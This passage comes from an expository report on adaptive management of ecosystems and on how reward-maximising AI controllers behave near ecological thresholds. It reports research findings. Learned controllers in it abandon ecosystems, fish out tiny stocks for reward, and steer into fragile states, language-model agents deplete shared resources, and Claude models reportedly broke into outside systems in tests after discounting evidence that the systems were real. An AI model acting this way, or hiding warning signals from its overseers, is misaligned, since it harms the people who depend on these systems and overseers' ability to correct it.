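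The next flood came in April 2023. Inspectors afterwards found damage in the pipes that carry water around the turbines, and the government turned down a proposed flood in spring 2025. The falling level of the reservoir has made the river warmer and let more non-native fish pass through the dam. Managers now have to operate the dam to limit these fish, a goal that barely figured in the 1996 test. Johnson and Pine describe the resulting pressure for a single authoritative prediction of how badly smallmouth bass will invade. They recommend that managers state rival hypotheses and decide beforehand which results would change the response.

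### Forests set aside for experiments

The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994 covers about 10 million hectares of federal forest in Washington, Oregon and northern California. Most of its rules protect old forest and the species that live there, including the northern spotted owl. The plan also set aside ten adaptive management areas, about 6% of the land, where foresters were supposed to test alternatives. In one area in the Oregon Cascades, foresters and researchers planned logging that imitated the pattern of historical fires.

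Most of the areas never became working experiments. A 2003 review by Stankey and colleagues, *Adaptive Management and the Northwest Forest Plan*, attributed this to rules that discouraged innovation, rising workloads with shrinking resources, and a lack of leadership. Foresters had permission to experiment but still had to follow most of the protections that applied elsewhere. Those protections had a purpose, since old forest takes centuries to replace, but they left little that foresters could test.

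Researchers learned useful things outside the areas. Long-term monitoring showed that spotted owls kept declining even where their habitat was protected, and that barred owls spreading from the east were a major cause. Researchers then removed barred owls from some places and left them in others. A 2021 study found that spotted owl numbers held nearly steady where researchers had removed barred owls and fell by about 12% a year where they had not. The experiment settled much of the argument about the cause. In 2024, the Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to kill large numbers of barred owls over 30 years, but people still disagree about whether it is right to kill one owl species to save another. The US Forest Service also published a draft revision of the whole forest plan in 2024.

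### Participation and incentives

Programmes seem to do better when the people who use a resource help to design them. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* describes an experiment from 2017 in which researchers changed the number of fish in 24 European lakes and tested different ways of involving recreational anglers. Anglers who took part in the process remembered more ecology and were more likely to change their beliefs about stocking lakes with fish. This is direct evidence that participation helps people learn, but weaker evidence that a government agency would then change its policy.

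In a comment on the experiment, Walters estimates that perhaps 10 of about 50 attempts to persuade agencies to test their policies led to some change, and that only a few agencies took the results seriously. Those agencies all had strong involvement from fishers or other users. Walters also gives a counterexample from California, where many people helped choose the size and location of marine protected areas under a law that required an adaptive approach, but there was little commitment to monitoring whether the areas worked. Participants get something immediately from choosing a protected area, but monitoring it costs money for years and may show that they chose badly.

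Johnson and Pine describe a committee on the Missouri River that gave government agencies, tribes and private groups a formal voice in plans to help endangered species. Independent scientific review helped build trust, but some members still worked outside the committee to limit actions they disliked. Lee would use adaptive management only after the opposing sides have agreed on the questions it should answer. This condition would prevent many programmes that would fail, but it would also exclude some of the disputes where better knowledge is most needed.

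Johnson and Pine argue that adaptive management fails predictably because of what institutions reward. A manager who proposes an experiment admits in public that the current policy may be wrong. The manager gets the blame if the experiment goes badly, but the benefits of a better policy may come years later, under someone else. Agencies also tend to promote people who follow procedure and avoid conflict, and those people eventually decide which risks the agency takes. By this account, managers who avoid experiments are behaving sensibly, so telling them that learning is valuable will have little effect.

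This helps explain Walters's three causes. Monitoring is easy to cut if nobody's career depends on it, and leaders are scarce if leading such a programme brings little reward. However, Johnson and Pine draw mainly on their own experience, earlier studies and a few cases, and do not compare agencies that reward learning with similar agencies that don't. They also need to explain why the duck programme has lasted for decades in an ordinary government bureaucracy.

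Their screening questions suggest an answer. Before starting, an agency should check whether it has the legal authority to act, whether the decision recurs, whether the parties can agree on measurable goals, and whether the options are limited. It should also check whether scientists can build plausible models, whether monitoring can test them, and whether it can change its decision later. A single "no" is reason to use another method. Duck hunting meets these conditions unusually well because one agency sets the rules every year, much of the monitoring already existed, and the agency can shorten the next season. In the experimental forests, changing a decision later was a problem from the start.

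For programmes that pass, Johnson and Pine recommend a dedicated analyst who has no policy agenda and can keep scientists, officials and users working on the same decision. They also recommend training, an up-to-date record of what the agency decided and why, and staff evaluations that credit people for changing course. The record takes little effort to keep and would help new staff understand old decisions. Changing how agencies evaluate and promote people is much harder, because the senior staff who would have to approve the change were promoted under the existing system.

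### What better sensing and computing could ease

Cheaper sensors could ease the shortage of monitoring, the first of Walters's causes. They would help most where people now measure little, as in many rivers, or where results arrive too late to use. For mallards, the gain would be small. The 2024 survey had a standard error of 0.25 million birds, compared with 1.43 million for the 2021 population, which the Service had to predict from models. In the worked example above, a perfect survey with the same natural variation would have raised the additive model's weight to 63% instead of 62%.

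More computing power could let managers on the Tallapoosa and in Delaware Bay consider more states, options or models than the few they used. Reinforcement learning, which Chapman and colleagues propose for such problems, can search far more possibilities in a simulator. But more computing does not always lead to much better decisions. The Fish and Wildlife Service cannot yet calculate the best hunting rules for all its main duck populations together, and its preliminary analyses suggest that such rules would perform only slightly better. More detailed models also need more data, which computing alone cannot supply.

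Software could also keep the decision record up to date, compare each prediction with the result and flag cases where all the models have failed. This would make it harder for an agency to overlook a surprise, though it could still choose to ignore one.

Some delays in learning are biological. Salmon take four years to return, and until the offspring have grown, no sensor can show how many will come back. Comparing stocks in different places can speed up learning, but only if there are several similar stocks and people agree to treat them differently. Managers of Delaware Bay have no second bay to compare it with, and they cannot undo an extinction to try another policy.

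Better technology does not give anyone the authority or incentive to act on what they learn, and people must still decide how much risk to a bird is acceptable for the sake of a bait fishery. The technology may even make officials less willing to admit uncertainty, if a precise-looking forecast lets them make a risky decision look well-founded.

Walters illustrated the practical limit in 1986 with the lake trout of the Great Lakes. Parasitic sea lampreys keep killing trout even when trout become scarce, so heavy fishing can make the population collapse suddenly. Average catches would be higher if managers let fishing increase until a collapse began and then cut it quickly. Existing monitoring could detect the start of a collapse in time. But cutting the catch might take years of political debate because a large tourist industry partly depended on the fishery.

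## How reward-maximising controllers behave near a threshold

When Walters calculated that it could be worthwhile to let a trout population start to collapse, other people could argue with him. A reward-maximising controller can learn the same kind of policy without anyone having proposed it.

### The best policy can lead to collapse

*When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) uses a model with two states, prosperous and degraded. In the prosperous state, low pressure on the environment earns a modest, certain reward. High pressure usually earns more, but carries a chance δ of collapse at each step. The degraded state earns nothing, and under low pressure it has a chance ρ of recovering at each step. A cautious policy always applies low pressure, while a risky policy applies high pressure in the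 prosperous state and low pressure in the degraded state.

The value of a policy is its average reward, with later rewards counting for less. Barfuss and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any starting state. It is sustainable if every state it visits in the long run has at least a minimum value, which people have to choose, and safe if all of those long-run states are prosperous.

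Suppose high pressure earns 1 a year and low pressure 0.5. High pressure has a 5% chance of causing a collapse each year, and a degraded system has a 1% chance of recovering. With a high reward of 1 and a discount factor γ, the risky policy has this value from a prosperous start:

(1 − δ)(1 − γ(1 − ρ)) / (1 − γ(1 − δ − ρ))

With γ at 0.95, the risky policy has a value of 0.528. The cautious policy earns 0.5 every year, so its value is 0.5, which makes the risky policy optimal. But the risky policy has a 64% chance of causing a collapse within 20 years and a 92% chance within 50, and a collapse is certain eventually. Recovery then takes about a century on average, and the degraded state has a value of 0.084. If people set the minimum at 0.3, the cautious policy is sustainable and safe, but the optimal policy is neither.

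| Discount factor | Risky policy, prosperous start | Risky policy, after a collapse | Cautious policy, prosperous start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.672 | 0.056 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.528 | 0.084 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.272 | 0.136 | 0.5 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.5 |

The best policy changes at a discount factor of about 0.956, so a designer who picked 0.96 instead of 0.95 would get a cautious controller. The risky controller in this example has the correct probabilities and calculates perfectly, so more data or better training would not prevent the collapse.

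Barfuss and colleagues also make rough estimates for real systems. For farmland that degrades over about a century and takes three centuries to recover, the risky policy is likely to be optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. The climate may be close to the boundary between the two policies, and fisheries could fall on either side. These estimates are illustrative, because one pair of probabilities can't describe the whole climate.

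### Whether the reward is at fault

One reply is that the designer chose the wrong reward or discounted the future too heavily. Discounting can certainly cause the problem. Colin Clark, a pioneer of the mathematics of fisheries, showed that maximising profit can mean fishing a species to extinction. According to *Sustainable and Optimal Harvesting in a Seasonally Harvested Fishery* (2026), this can happen when the discount rate is higher than the population's growth rate. If a stock can grow by at most 3% a year and money earns 5%, an owner interested only in profit would make the most by catching and selling all the fish now, provided the last ones are still worth catching.

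However, Barfuss and colleagues find that the three goals can still conflict without discounting. If the chance of recovery in the example were 20% a year instead of 1%, the risky policy would be worth 0.76 without discounting. It would beat the cautious policy even though the system would collapse repeatedly and spend a fifth of its time degraded. Some people might accept that trade-off, but fishers who go out of business during a collapse can't wait for the recovery, and an average over all years doesn't show their loss. Part of the conflict also comes from the strict definition of "safe", which allows no risk of collapse. If recovery is impossible, the risky policy is worth nothing without discounting, so removing discounting is enough to make the cautious policy optimal.

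The designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the system collapses. In the original example, with γ at 0.95, a penalty just above 1 makes the cautious policy better. If the chance of collapse were 1% a year instead of 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 41, because a rare collapse has little effect on the average. The designer therefore can't tell how large the penalty should be without knowing how likely a collapse is. A limit imposed from outside removes the need to choose a penalty, but someone still has to decide where to set the limit.

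Economists have reached different conclusions about whether the threat of a regime shift should make harvesting more cautious. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) describes models in which the threat calls for more caution, and a 1988 model in which it can call for either more caution or more aggressive harvesting. If a collapse would destroy the fish anyway, there is a case for catching them first. In another model, with a fixed tipping point, the threat never leads to extra caution. Designers therefore can't assume that a controller will keep a safety margin just because its simulator includes a threshold.

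Some learning methods give extra weight to bad outcomes. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* finds that this pessimism helps avoid a collapse when there is a trade-off between risk and reward. But optimism helped when several learners had to coordinate, so pessimism may not suit a resource that many controllers share.

### A learned controller and a drifting threshold

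Researchers usually can't calculate the best policy for a large ecosystem, so they train a controller in a simulator and observe what it does. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues did this for an ecosystem whose environment slowly deteriorates, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021). An index of environmental pressure starts at 0.19 and rises each year unless the controller spends on conservation to hold it down. At about 0.215 the ecosystem falls into a poor state, and because of hysteresis it recovers only if the index drops to 0.165. The reward is the benefit people get from the ecosystem minus the cost of conservation, and doubling the conservation effort in one year quadruples that year's cost.

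Lapeyrolerie and colleagues compared the controller with a rule that always spent just enough to cancel the deterioration. The rule left the ecosystems close to the threshold, and random shocks eventually pushed most of the 100 simulated ecosystems over it. The same fixed spending was then too low to bring them back. The learned controller spent much more at the beginning and overtook the rule in reward only at about the 200th step. It kept the ecosystems further from the threshold and rescued most of those that crossed it. In three runs, the ecosystem declined so far that the controller stopped spending on it.

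In those three runs, as in the two-state model, the controller abandoned an ecosystem when rescuing it seemed to cost more than it would bring in. The other 97 are good evidence that a learned controller can keep away from a threshold if the simulator includes one and the reward counts the loss from crossing it. However, the fixed rule was a weak comparison because it did not respond to the ecosystem's condition. A simple rule that increased spending as conditions worsened might have done nearly as well, but Lapeyrolerie and colleagues did not test one.

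### Where simple rules do as well

Fisheries are a harder test for a learned controller because managers already have good simple rules. Under constant escapement, boats catch everything above a target stock and stop fishing when the stock is below it. Under constant mortality, they catch the same fraction of the stock every year. Constant escapement is known to be the best policy for the simplest simulated fishery. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues found that a learned controller earned almost exactly the same reward there and left slightly more fish in the water.

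*Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) compared learned controllers with both rules in four simulated fisheries. They tried many settings of each rule and kept the best. Each policy then had 100 runs of up to 200 years, and a run ended early if any species fell to about 5–10% of its natural level. In the three-species fisheries, a predator eats two competing species.

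| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species near a tipping point | Learned controller matches constant escapement; constant mortality does much worse |
| Three species, boats catch one | All policies do about equally well |
| Three species, boats catch two | Learned controller does best, followed by constant mortality |
| The same, but one species' growth rate halves over 100 years | Learned controller does best, followed by constant mortality |

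The learned controller did better in the last two fisheries because it reduced fishing when the predator became scarce. The simple rules ignored the predator, and its near-extinction was the main reason runs ended early. A lower constant fishing mortality could prevent many of these failures, but it considerably reduced the catch. The learned policy looked much like constant escapement with a target that depended on the other species, so a modest change to the constant-escapement rule might achieve much of the improvement.

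A later study, *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025), simulated walleye, a freshwater fish popular with anglers in Alberta. About one year in 40 produces at least ten times the usual number of young. The study compared policies on three goals: total catch, a steady catch, and catch of "trophy" fish more than ten years old. The table gives average scores over 500 simulations of 1,000 years each.

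| Policy | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mortality | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| The same type of rule, with optimised settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned, using stock size | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned, using stock size and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For the first two goals, an optimised simple rule did as well as either learned policy. For trophy fish, the learned policy that used average weight scored about 30% higher than any other. After a very good breeding year, it held back until the young fish had grown large, then caught up to three-quarters of them in a year. The gain depended on the average-weight data, since the learned policy without it did no better than constant mortality. The study did not test a simple rule that used average weight, so it is unclear how much of the gain required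 a neural network.

The trophy results also show that the searches did not always find the best policy. Both the optimised precautionary rule and a neural network can reproduce a constant-mortality policy, but both scored lower than that policy over 500 simulations, by more than chance would explain. The study is weak evidence about thresholds, because a small walleye stock in the model produces more young per adult than a large one and has no second stable state.

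A very simple method can also beat a learned one. In *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026), a rule that tried every possible next step in the simulator and took the best one outscored the learned controller on all 24 useful test maps. Looking one step ahead works when good steps add up, but it would miss a threshold several steps away. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) finds that exact methods generally match or beat learning wherever they are feasible to compute. Rawat also warns that a learning method can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it. Comparing a learned controller with a well-tuned simple rule is therefore a sensible first check.

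### Rare states and incomplete rewards

A controller may get little training in the states where a mistake matters most. In the single-species fishery, the learned controller from *Pretty Darn Good Control* sometimes fished heavily when the stock was already very small. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suspect that it learned to do this early in training, when the stock often went extinct anyway and catching the last fish earned a little extra reward. As the controller improved, it seldom encountered such small stocks, so training did not fully remove the behaviour. The flaw hardly affected its average score, but it could be disastrous if disease reduced a real stock to that level.

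The penalty in the same study shows that a reward can also give the wrong weight to timing. The penalty for a near-extinction in year t was 100/t, which is 10 in year 10 but only 1 in year 100. The controller also lost the catch from any remaining years, but that loss shrank as the end of the 200 years approached. People who depend on the fishery in year 201 would probably want later near-extinctions to be penalised more heavily than earlier ones.

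In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) tested two rewards for a controller in a simplified model of the climate and the world economy. The controller could tax carbon and subsidise renewable energy, slow economic growth, or do both. It had to keep carbon in the atmosphere below a ceiling and economic output above a floor. The "survival" reward was 1 for every step within these limits, while the "distance" reward increased with the system's distance from them.

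With the distance reward, the controller always reached a secure region, where the system would remain within the limits without further intervention. With the survival reward, it sometimes steered the world into a fossil-fuel economy close to the limits. The system could stay within the limits there only if the controller kept intervening, and no available action led back to the secure region. The survival reward was 1 per step in both places, so it gave the controller no reason to prefer the secure region. If people later switched the controller off, the system would stay within the limits in the secure region but not in the fossil-fuel economy.

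Learned controllers also stayed within the limits by following paths that an earlier method had classified as impossible. Learning was less reliable in a second model, which had seven variables. For part of its training, the controller did nothing between years 20 and 60 and broke the carbon limit after year 100. It later learned to act earlier, but its results worsened again as training continued. Strnad and colleagues suggest that records of later years had displaced those of early decisions in its training data.

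A controller may not learn to prevent an irreversible loss even when its reward penalises that loss. *BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) simulates northern forests in which a controller chooses each year how many trees to plant or remove and what share should be conifers. It can earn reward for storing carbon and for keeping permafrost frozen. Because thawed permafrost often can't be restored, the permafrost reward counts warming of the deep soil 2.5 times as heavily as cooling. Controllers quickly learned to store carbon, but those rewarded only for protecting permafrost barely improved. This may be because the effects of planting take decades to appear, or because the available actions have little effect on permafrost.

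Several controllers can exhaust a shared resource even if none of them has trained on it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites a 2024 test called GovSim in which most groups of agents built on language models failed to preserve a renewable resource. Newer agents may do better, but how power is divided among them also matters. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents drew on a pool of $120 that collapsed if it fell to $12. Groups with equal power kept the pool nearly full for 12 rounds, while groups with unequal power exhausted it sooner and more often.

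### From the simulator to the real system

A controller can train far faster in a simulator than in a real ecosystem. The walleye controllers trained for 6 million simulated years in just under two hours. A policy trained this way may perform worse in reality, a loss engineers call the sim-to-real gap. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), a controller scored about 11.6 times the human level in simulation but less than 3% of the human level on real hardware. That test did not involve an ecosystem, so the drop for an ecosystem controller may be larger or smaller.

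*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) traces the gap between simulation and reality to differences in observations, actions, the system's response and the reward. In a fishery, the simulator counts every fish, but a real stock survey may miss some, and boats may catch more than the quota allows. The stock may grow more slowly than the model predicts, or the size of the catch may be a poor measure of what people value.

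Near a threshold, a small error in the model can cause a collapse. In the harvest model that Dakos and colleagues used, the largest steady catch comes at a fishing pressure of 2.600, and the stock collapses just above 2.604. A controller that picks one constant pressure to maximise the long-run catch in a simulator without random shocks will choose 2.600. If real fish grow 5% more slowly than the simulated ones, the threshold is about 2.47, so the stock collapses and the catch falls from 2.5 to about 0.4. A pressure of 2.4 would avoid the collapse and reduce the simulated catch by only 6%.

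A controller that measured the stock accurately and reduced fishing as the stock fell could avoid this collapse even with the wrong growth rate. But *Pretty Darn Good Control* assumes that managers know the exact size of every population and that boats follow their instructions perfectly. When Strnad and colleagues added random errors to the controller's observations, its performance fell sharply in the more complex model. The walleye study included survey errors of about 10%, and the simple rules did about as well there for two of the three goals.

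Most of the learning methods in these studies are "model-free", meaning the controller chooses its actions without an explicit model of the ecosystem. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues see this as an advantage because ecologists rarely know the right model. However, somebody still has to write a model for the simulator, and the controller can learn that model's errors. In *Pretty Darn Good Control*, the learned policy kept its advantage over constant escapement when researchers randomly changed the model's parameters, typically by up to 20%. But they trained a new controller for each changed model, so the test does not show how a controller would perform if its own simulator were wrong.

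Chapman and colleagues warn that a controller trained in one simulator may depend on details as minor as the units of measurement or the length of a run. They recommend training in many different simulators. A second program can also search for changes likely to make the controller fail, so that the controller can train on those too. This should help if the real system resembles at least some of the simulated ones, but varied training also makes learning harder. When Dsouza and colleagues varied the site and the weather, standard methods that try to learn one policy for every balance of carbon and permafrost failed. A simple method that selected which sites to train on did better.

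Climate change makes it harder to choose those simulators, because past records may not describe future conditions. The learned controller in *Pretty Darn Good Control* coped with a falling growth rate, but it had trained on that same decline. The decline followed a fixed schedule and stopped after 100 years. A real species might decline faster, or a new predator might arrive. Chapman and colleagues do not expect reinforcement learning to solve this problem easily.

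Historical data can help engineers check a simulator, but such data show only the results of actions people took. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues gave their fishery controller the estimated stocks of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. The controller recommended a lower quota than the actual catch in every year and would eventually have closed the fishery. These quotas look sensible for a declining stock, but nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered under them. Data from near a threshold are especially scarce, since each collapse may provide only one example.

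Language-model agents have a similar gap between tests and real use, which *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes in the same four terms. Such an agent may also mistake a real system for a simulated one. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real when they broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An agent that made this mistake while operating a dam might flood a village with a release it believed was simulated.

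## Why smoothing out fluctuations can make a system more fragile

Fishers, farmers and water companies can plan more easily when supplies hardly change from year to year. That is why the walleye study treated a steady catch as a goal in itself, and why a designer might reward a controller for steadiness. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, argue that managers who hold a natural system steady often weaken it, because a system loses resilience when its natural range of variation is narrowed. Holling and Sundstrom (2015), in *Adaptive Management a Personal History*, define resilience as the ability to go through a disturbance, change and reorganise while keeping the same basic structure and ways of functioning.

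Holling and Meffe also describe how managers change under command and control, their name for top-down management that responds to each surprise with more control. This approach often succeeds at first. The managing agency then drops research and monitoring and concentrates on controlling more efficiently. Meanwhile, people invest heavily in whatever the control protects, demand more control, and overlook the underlying change as it builds up. Holling and Meffe's examples are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

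### Fire suppression

In the dry ponderosa pine forests of the American Southwest, small fires used to burn along the ground every few years to every couple of decades. They cleared dead needles and young trees but left most of the big trees alive. In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted a rule that crews should control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after someone reported it. The rule lasted until the 1970s. Without fires, litter and small trees built up, and small trees can carry flames from the ground into the crowns of the large ones.

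American crews stop about 98% of wildfires while they are small, and the other 2% or so account for most of the area burned. Even without extra fuel, suppression changes which fires people experience. Suppose lightning starts 100 fires, 90 in mild weather and 10 in hot, windy weather. Crews put out all 90 of the mild-weather fires and 8 of the others, or 98% in total. Both of the fires that escape burn in hot, windy weather, whereas without suppression only one fire in ten would.

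Fire suppression doesn't explain severe fires in every forest. The 1988 fires in Yellowstone burned about 36% of the park, mostly because of drought and wind. Much of the park is lodgepole pine forest, which naturally burns in large fires a century or more apart. A warmer climate has also made fires worse in many places, so suppression is only part of the reason for the severe fires of recent decades.

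### Moving variation from short to long timescales

A manager who smooths a system may only be moving the variation to a different timescale. Suppose the weather brings an independent surprise each year, good or bad, with a variance of 1. To avoid abrupt jumps, the manager adds half of each surprise to the following year, so that a moderately bad year follows a very bad one. If e(t) is the surprise in year t, the outcome is

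y(t) = e(t) + 0.5·e(t−1)

The variance of the year-to-year change falls from 2 to 1.5, which makes it easier to plan for next year. But bad years now come in runs, so the variance of the ten-year total rises from 10 to 21.5.

Engineers look at this one frequency at a time. In the example, the variance at a frequency of f cycles per year is 1.25 + cos(2πf) times what it would be without the manager. This ratio is 0.25 for swings that repeat every two years, 1.25 for four-year swings, and approaches 2.25 for very slow ones. The logarithm of the ratio, averaged over all frequencies, is exactly zero, so reducing variance at some frequencies increases it at others. This is a case of Bode's law, which applies to linear systems, those that respond in proportion to a disturbance. It is also called the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another.

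The law does not determine which frequencies get worse. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* describes feedback that regulates the number of cells in a population. Strengthening this feedback further reduces slow fluctuations but amplifies medium-speed ones.

For a system with a threshold, slow swings are usually more dangerous than fast ones. In the harvest model from the section on regime shifts, the stock survived 5 units of time at a fishing pressure above the threshold but collapsed after 12. A run of bad years can do the same damage as a long overshoot, even if no single year is extreme.

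### Three simulated ecosystems

Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, tested whether smoothing changes the safe region, the range of conditions in which a system is unlikely to cross a known threshold. They compared three established models with thresholds, each with and without a manager who reduced variation over two to four years by adjusting for a weighted average of past years.

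The first model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. The lake stays clear while less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre flow in each year. Between 1.47 and 1.84, phosphorus cycles between the mud and the water, and above 1.84 the lake settles into a murky state with algal blooms. The simulated manager briefly raised or lowered the discharge from a source such as a sewage plant to offset recent shocks. This reduced fluctuations shorter than about six years but amplified longer ones. The lake then left its clear state at a lower phosphorus inflow than it did without the smoothing.

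The second model is of a fish population, which Carpenter and colleagues simulated for 100,000 time steps at each harvest rate. In one version, the manager smoothed the environmental shocks, which would rarely be possible at sea. In the other, the manager adjusted the catch to keep it steady, as a real agency might. In both, the population collapsed at a lower harvest rate than it did without smoothing. The second version is weaker evidence about the effect of reducing variation alone, because steadying the catch also slightly raised its average. But the first version left the harvest rule unchanged, and the lake model left the average inflow unchanged, so smoothing was enough to cause harm in those cases.

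In the third model, grass competes with woody plants on a dry rangeland grazed by cattle. The manager used fire, cutting or herbicide on the woody plants to keep the amount of grass steady. Without this smoothing, grass declined gradually as the number of cattle rose and settled at about 500 units. With it, grass collapsed at a lower number of cattle, leaving only woody plants. Carpenter and colleagues then tried the reverse, reducing the slow swings and accepting larger fast ones. Grass stayed plentiful at every cattle density they tested.

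Smoothing can shrink the safe region in these three models, but they were chosen because they have thresholds, so they don't establish how often this happens. Carpenter and colleagues note that no theory as complete as Bode's law exists for systems like these, whose responses are not proportional to their inputs. The simulated managers also followed a fixed smoothing rule whatever the state of the system, whereas a real operator who saw Lake Mendota turning murky would probably cut the discharge. *Should I stay or should I go?* finds a similar trade-off between low variance and a large safe region in a model of human foragers who use two habitats, so the effect isn't limited to these three models.

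### Other costs of steadiness

Carpenter and colleagues list other ways smoothing can do harm, which they draw from earlier research and did not simulate. One is that managers learn less about an ecosystem when they keep it within a narrow range of conditions, as they did with the Fraser River salmon. Carpenter and colleagues make the same point about the precautionary principle, which keeps managers within the range of actions that have worked before.

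Smoothing can also hide the rise in variance that may signal an approaching threshold. And it can remove the moderate stress that makes living things hardier and maintains a mix of species that respond differently to shocks.

People also adapt to steadiness. In the Goulburn-Broken catchment in Australia, irrigated farms adapted well to the price and weather swings that affect a few valuable crops. But the standardised way of growing those crops made the groundwater salty and brought the whole region close to a threshold. The Pumpa irrigation system in Nepal coped well with familiar variations in water supply but became vulnerable to long-term changes in climate and in the institutions that managed the water.

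Levees are a more familiar case. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Don't fence me in* describes how they prevent routine floods so well that whole communities move onto the former floodplain, which makes the flood that eventually breaks through far more destructive. *The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters* calls this growth in exposure the levee effect. A levee may still be worth building. If it reduces flooding from once every 10 years to once every 100, average losses rise only if the property at risk grows more than tenfold. If the property grows less than that, people lose less on average but face a rarer and larger disaster, which a town may find harder to recover from.

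### When an AI does the smoothing

The managers in these simulations followed simple rules, so extending the results to AI is an inference. An AI controller that takes readings every few minutes and adjusts many settings at once could remove fluctuations that human managers have to tolerate. The amount of harm this does probably depends on how smoothing makes the system fragile.

Whether an AI controller would shrink the safe region depends largely on its reward. If the reward favours small changes from year to year, training may produce the same trade-off as in the three models. Discounting future rewards makes this more likely, because a distant collapse then carries little weight. But a controller can learn to stay away from a threshold, as the one Lapeyrolerie and colleagues tested usually did. Good forecasts would also help. The manager in the rainfall example can react to a shock only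 after it happens, but a controller that predicted it could prepare.

Hidden warnings seem to be a more serious problem for a tight controller. In the harvest model, raising the fishing pressure from 1 to 2.6 makes the variance of the stock more than ten times as large. Suppose a controller also corrects half of every deviation in each unit of time, by releasing young fish or catching extra ones. At a pressure of 2.6, this lowers the autocorrelation from 0.96 to 0.46. The same rise in pressure then increases the variance by only about 27%, so someone watching the stock would notice very little.

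The controller protects the stock while it is running, because disturbances fade quickly. If somebody switches it off, though, the stock of 5.0 will barely recover from disturbances and will collapse if it falls below 4.6. A partial remedy is to record every correction along with the state of the stock. An analyst who knows that the controller removed half of each deviation can add the 0.5 back and recover the true figure of 0.96. That would be harder with a neural network that changes dozens of settings in response to hundreds of readings.

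An AI controller that smooths out fluctuations should cause the same loss of information. If it always keeps a reservoir between 58 and 62 million cubic metres, engineers collect no records of how the system behaves at 40 million. Engineers who use those records to retrain the controller or check its simulator will know least about the conditions in which they most need the controller to work. Deliberate experiments could provide some of the missing data, if people allow them.

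Whether smoothing out fluctuations makes a system less tolerant of stress depends on what the controller regulates. A river plant that needs occasional floods will suffer whether a person or an AI prevents them, and an AI might prevent more of them. An electrical transformer doesn't get stronger from occasional overheating, so preventing the overheating doesn't make it more fragile.

### Why grid frequency is different

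Keeping a system steady does not always make it fragile. Power grids, for example, need a steady frequency. Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz, and its operators normally keep it within 0.05 hertz of that. Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because the generators slow down. At 49 hertz, automatic systems start disconnecting customers to prevent a wider collapse.

Frequency control works because reserves can absorb variation that would otherwise change the grid's frequency. When a power station fails, others raise their output within seconds and batteries discharge. Continental Europe keeps about 3,000 megawatts of the fastest reserve for this, so losing a 1,000-megawatt station uses about a third of it. Operators can measure how much reserve remains and replace what they have used.

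| | Grid frequency | Fire in a dry forest |
|---|---|---|
| Where the variation goes | Output of power stations and batteries | Fuel that builds up for decades |
| How soon people can detect it | Seconds | Years, through forest surveys |
| Effect of steadiness on the danger point | Little, since equipment settings determine it | Lowers it, since more fuel means milder weather can cause a severe fire |
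| Time needed to restore the margin | Minutes to hours | Years of thinning and controlled burning |

Smoothing therefore seems safest when the variation moves into a reserve that people can measure and refill, and when the system doesn't depend on the disturbance. This conclusion comes from comparing a few cases, and no study has tested it as a general rule. It explains why the same grid can be safe in one respect and fragile in another. Before the Iberian blackout, operators damped the oscillations in ways that reduced the voltage margin, and they could not restore it quickly enough.

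The variation can also move from the grid into another system. Harris Dam on the Tallapoosa River released water in bursts to meet demand for electricity, so changes in customers' use became changes in the river's flow. A controller that scores only the grid's performance would count this as a success.

### Choosing which variation to keep

Holling and Meffe propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should retain critical types and ranges of natural variation, but deciding which ones are critical is difficult. *Geodiversity and resilience*, a review of research on landforms and other non-living parts of nature, gives the examples of letting floodplains flood and coasts move, even if this makes conditions less predictable in the short term. In dry forests, the equivalent is deliberately burning litter in mild weather.

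Allowing variation also has risks, mostly for the people nearby. In 2022, two controlled burns by the US Forest Service in New Mexico escaped and grew into a fire that covered about 138,000 hectares. Carpenter and colleagues expect managers and the public to resist larger short-term swings, whatever the long-term benefit.

The simplest change to a learned controller is to replace its target with a permitted range, so that it is not penalized when a stock or a water level moves within that range. However, such a controller may settle close to the edge of the range, as one did in the climate model that Strnad and colleagues used. A reward that increases with distance from the limits would still let a fish stock rise and fall, but the designer would need to know roughly where the dangerous limit is and notice if it moved.

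## Penalising a controller for losing options

Even a designer who knows where the dangerous limits are may fail to think of something else the controller could damage. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty that lowers the reward whenever an action closes off future states. The idea is close to quasi-option value, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate what each option is worth. At each step, the controller receives

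r − β·d(s; b)

Here r is the ordinary reward, s is the state after the action, and b is the baseline state the designer compares s with. The term d measures how much the controller has lost relative to b, and β sets how heavily that loss counts.

### Returning to the starting state

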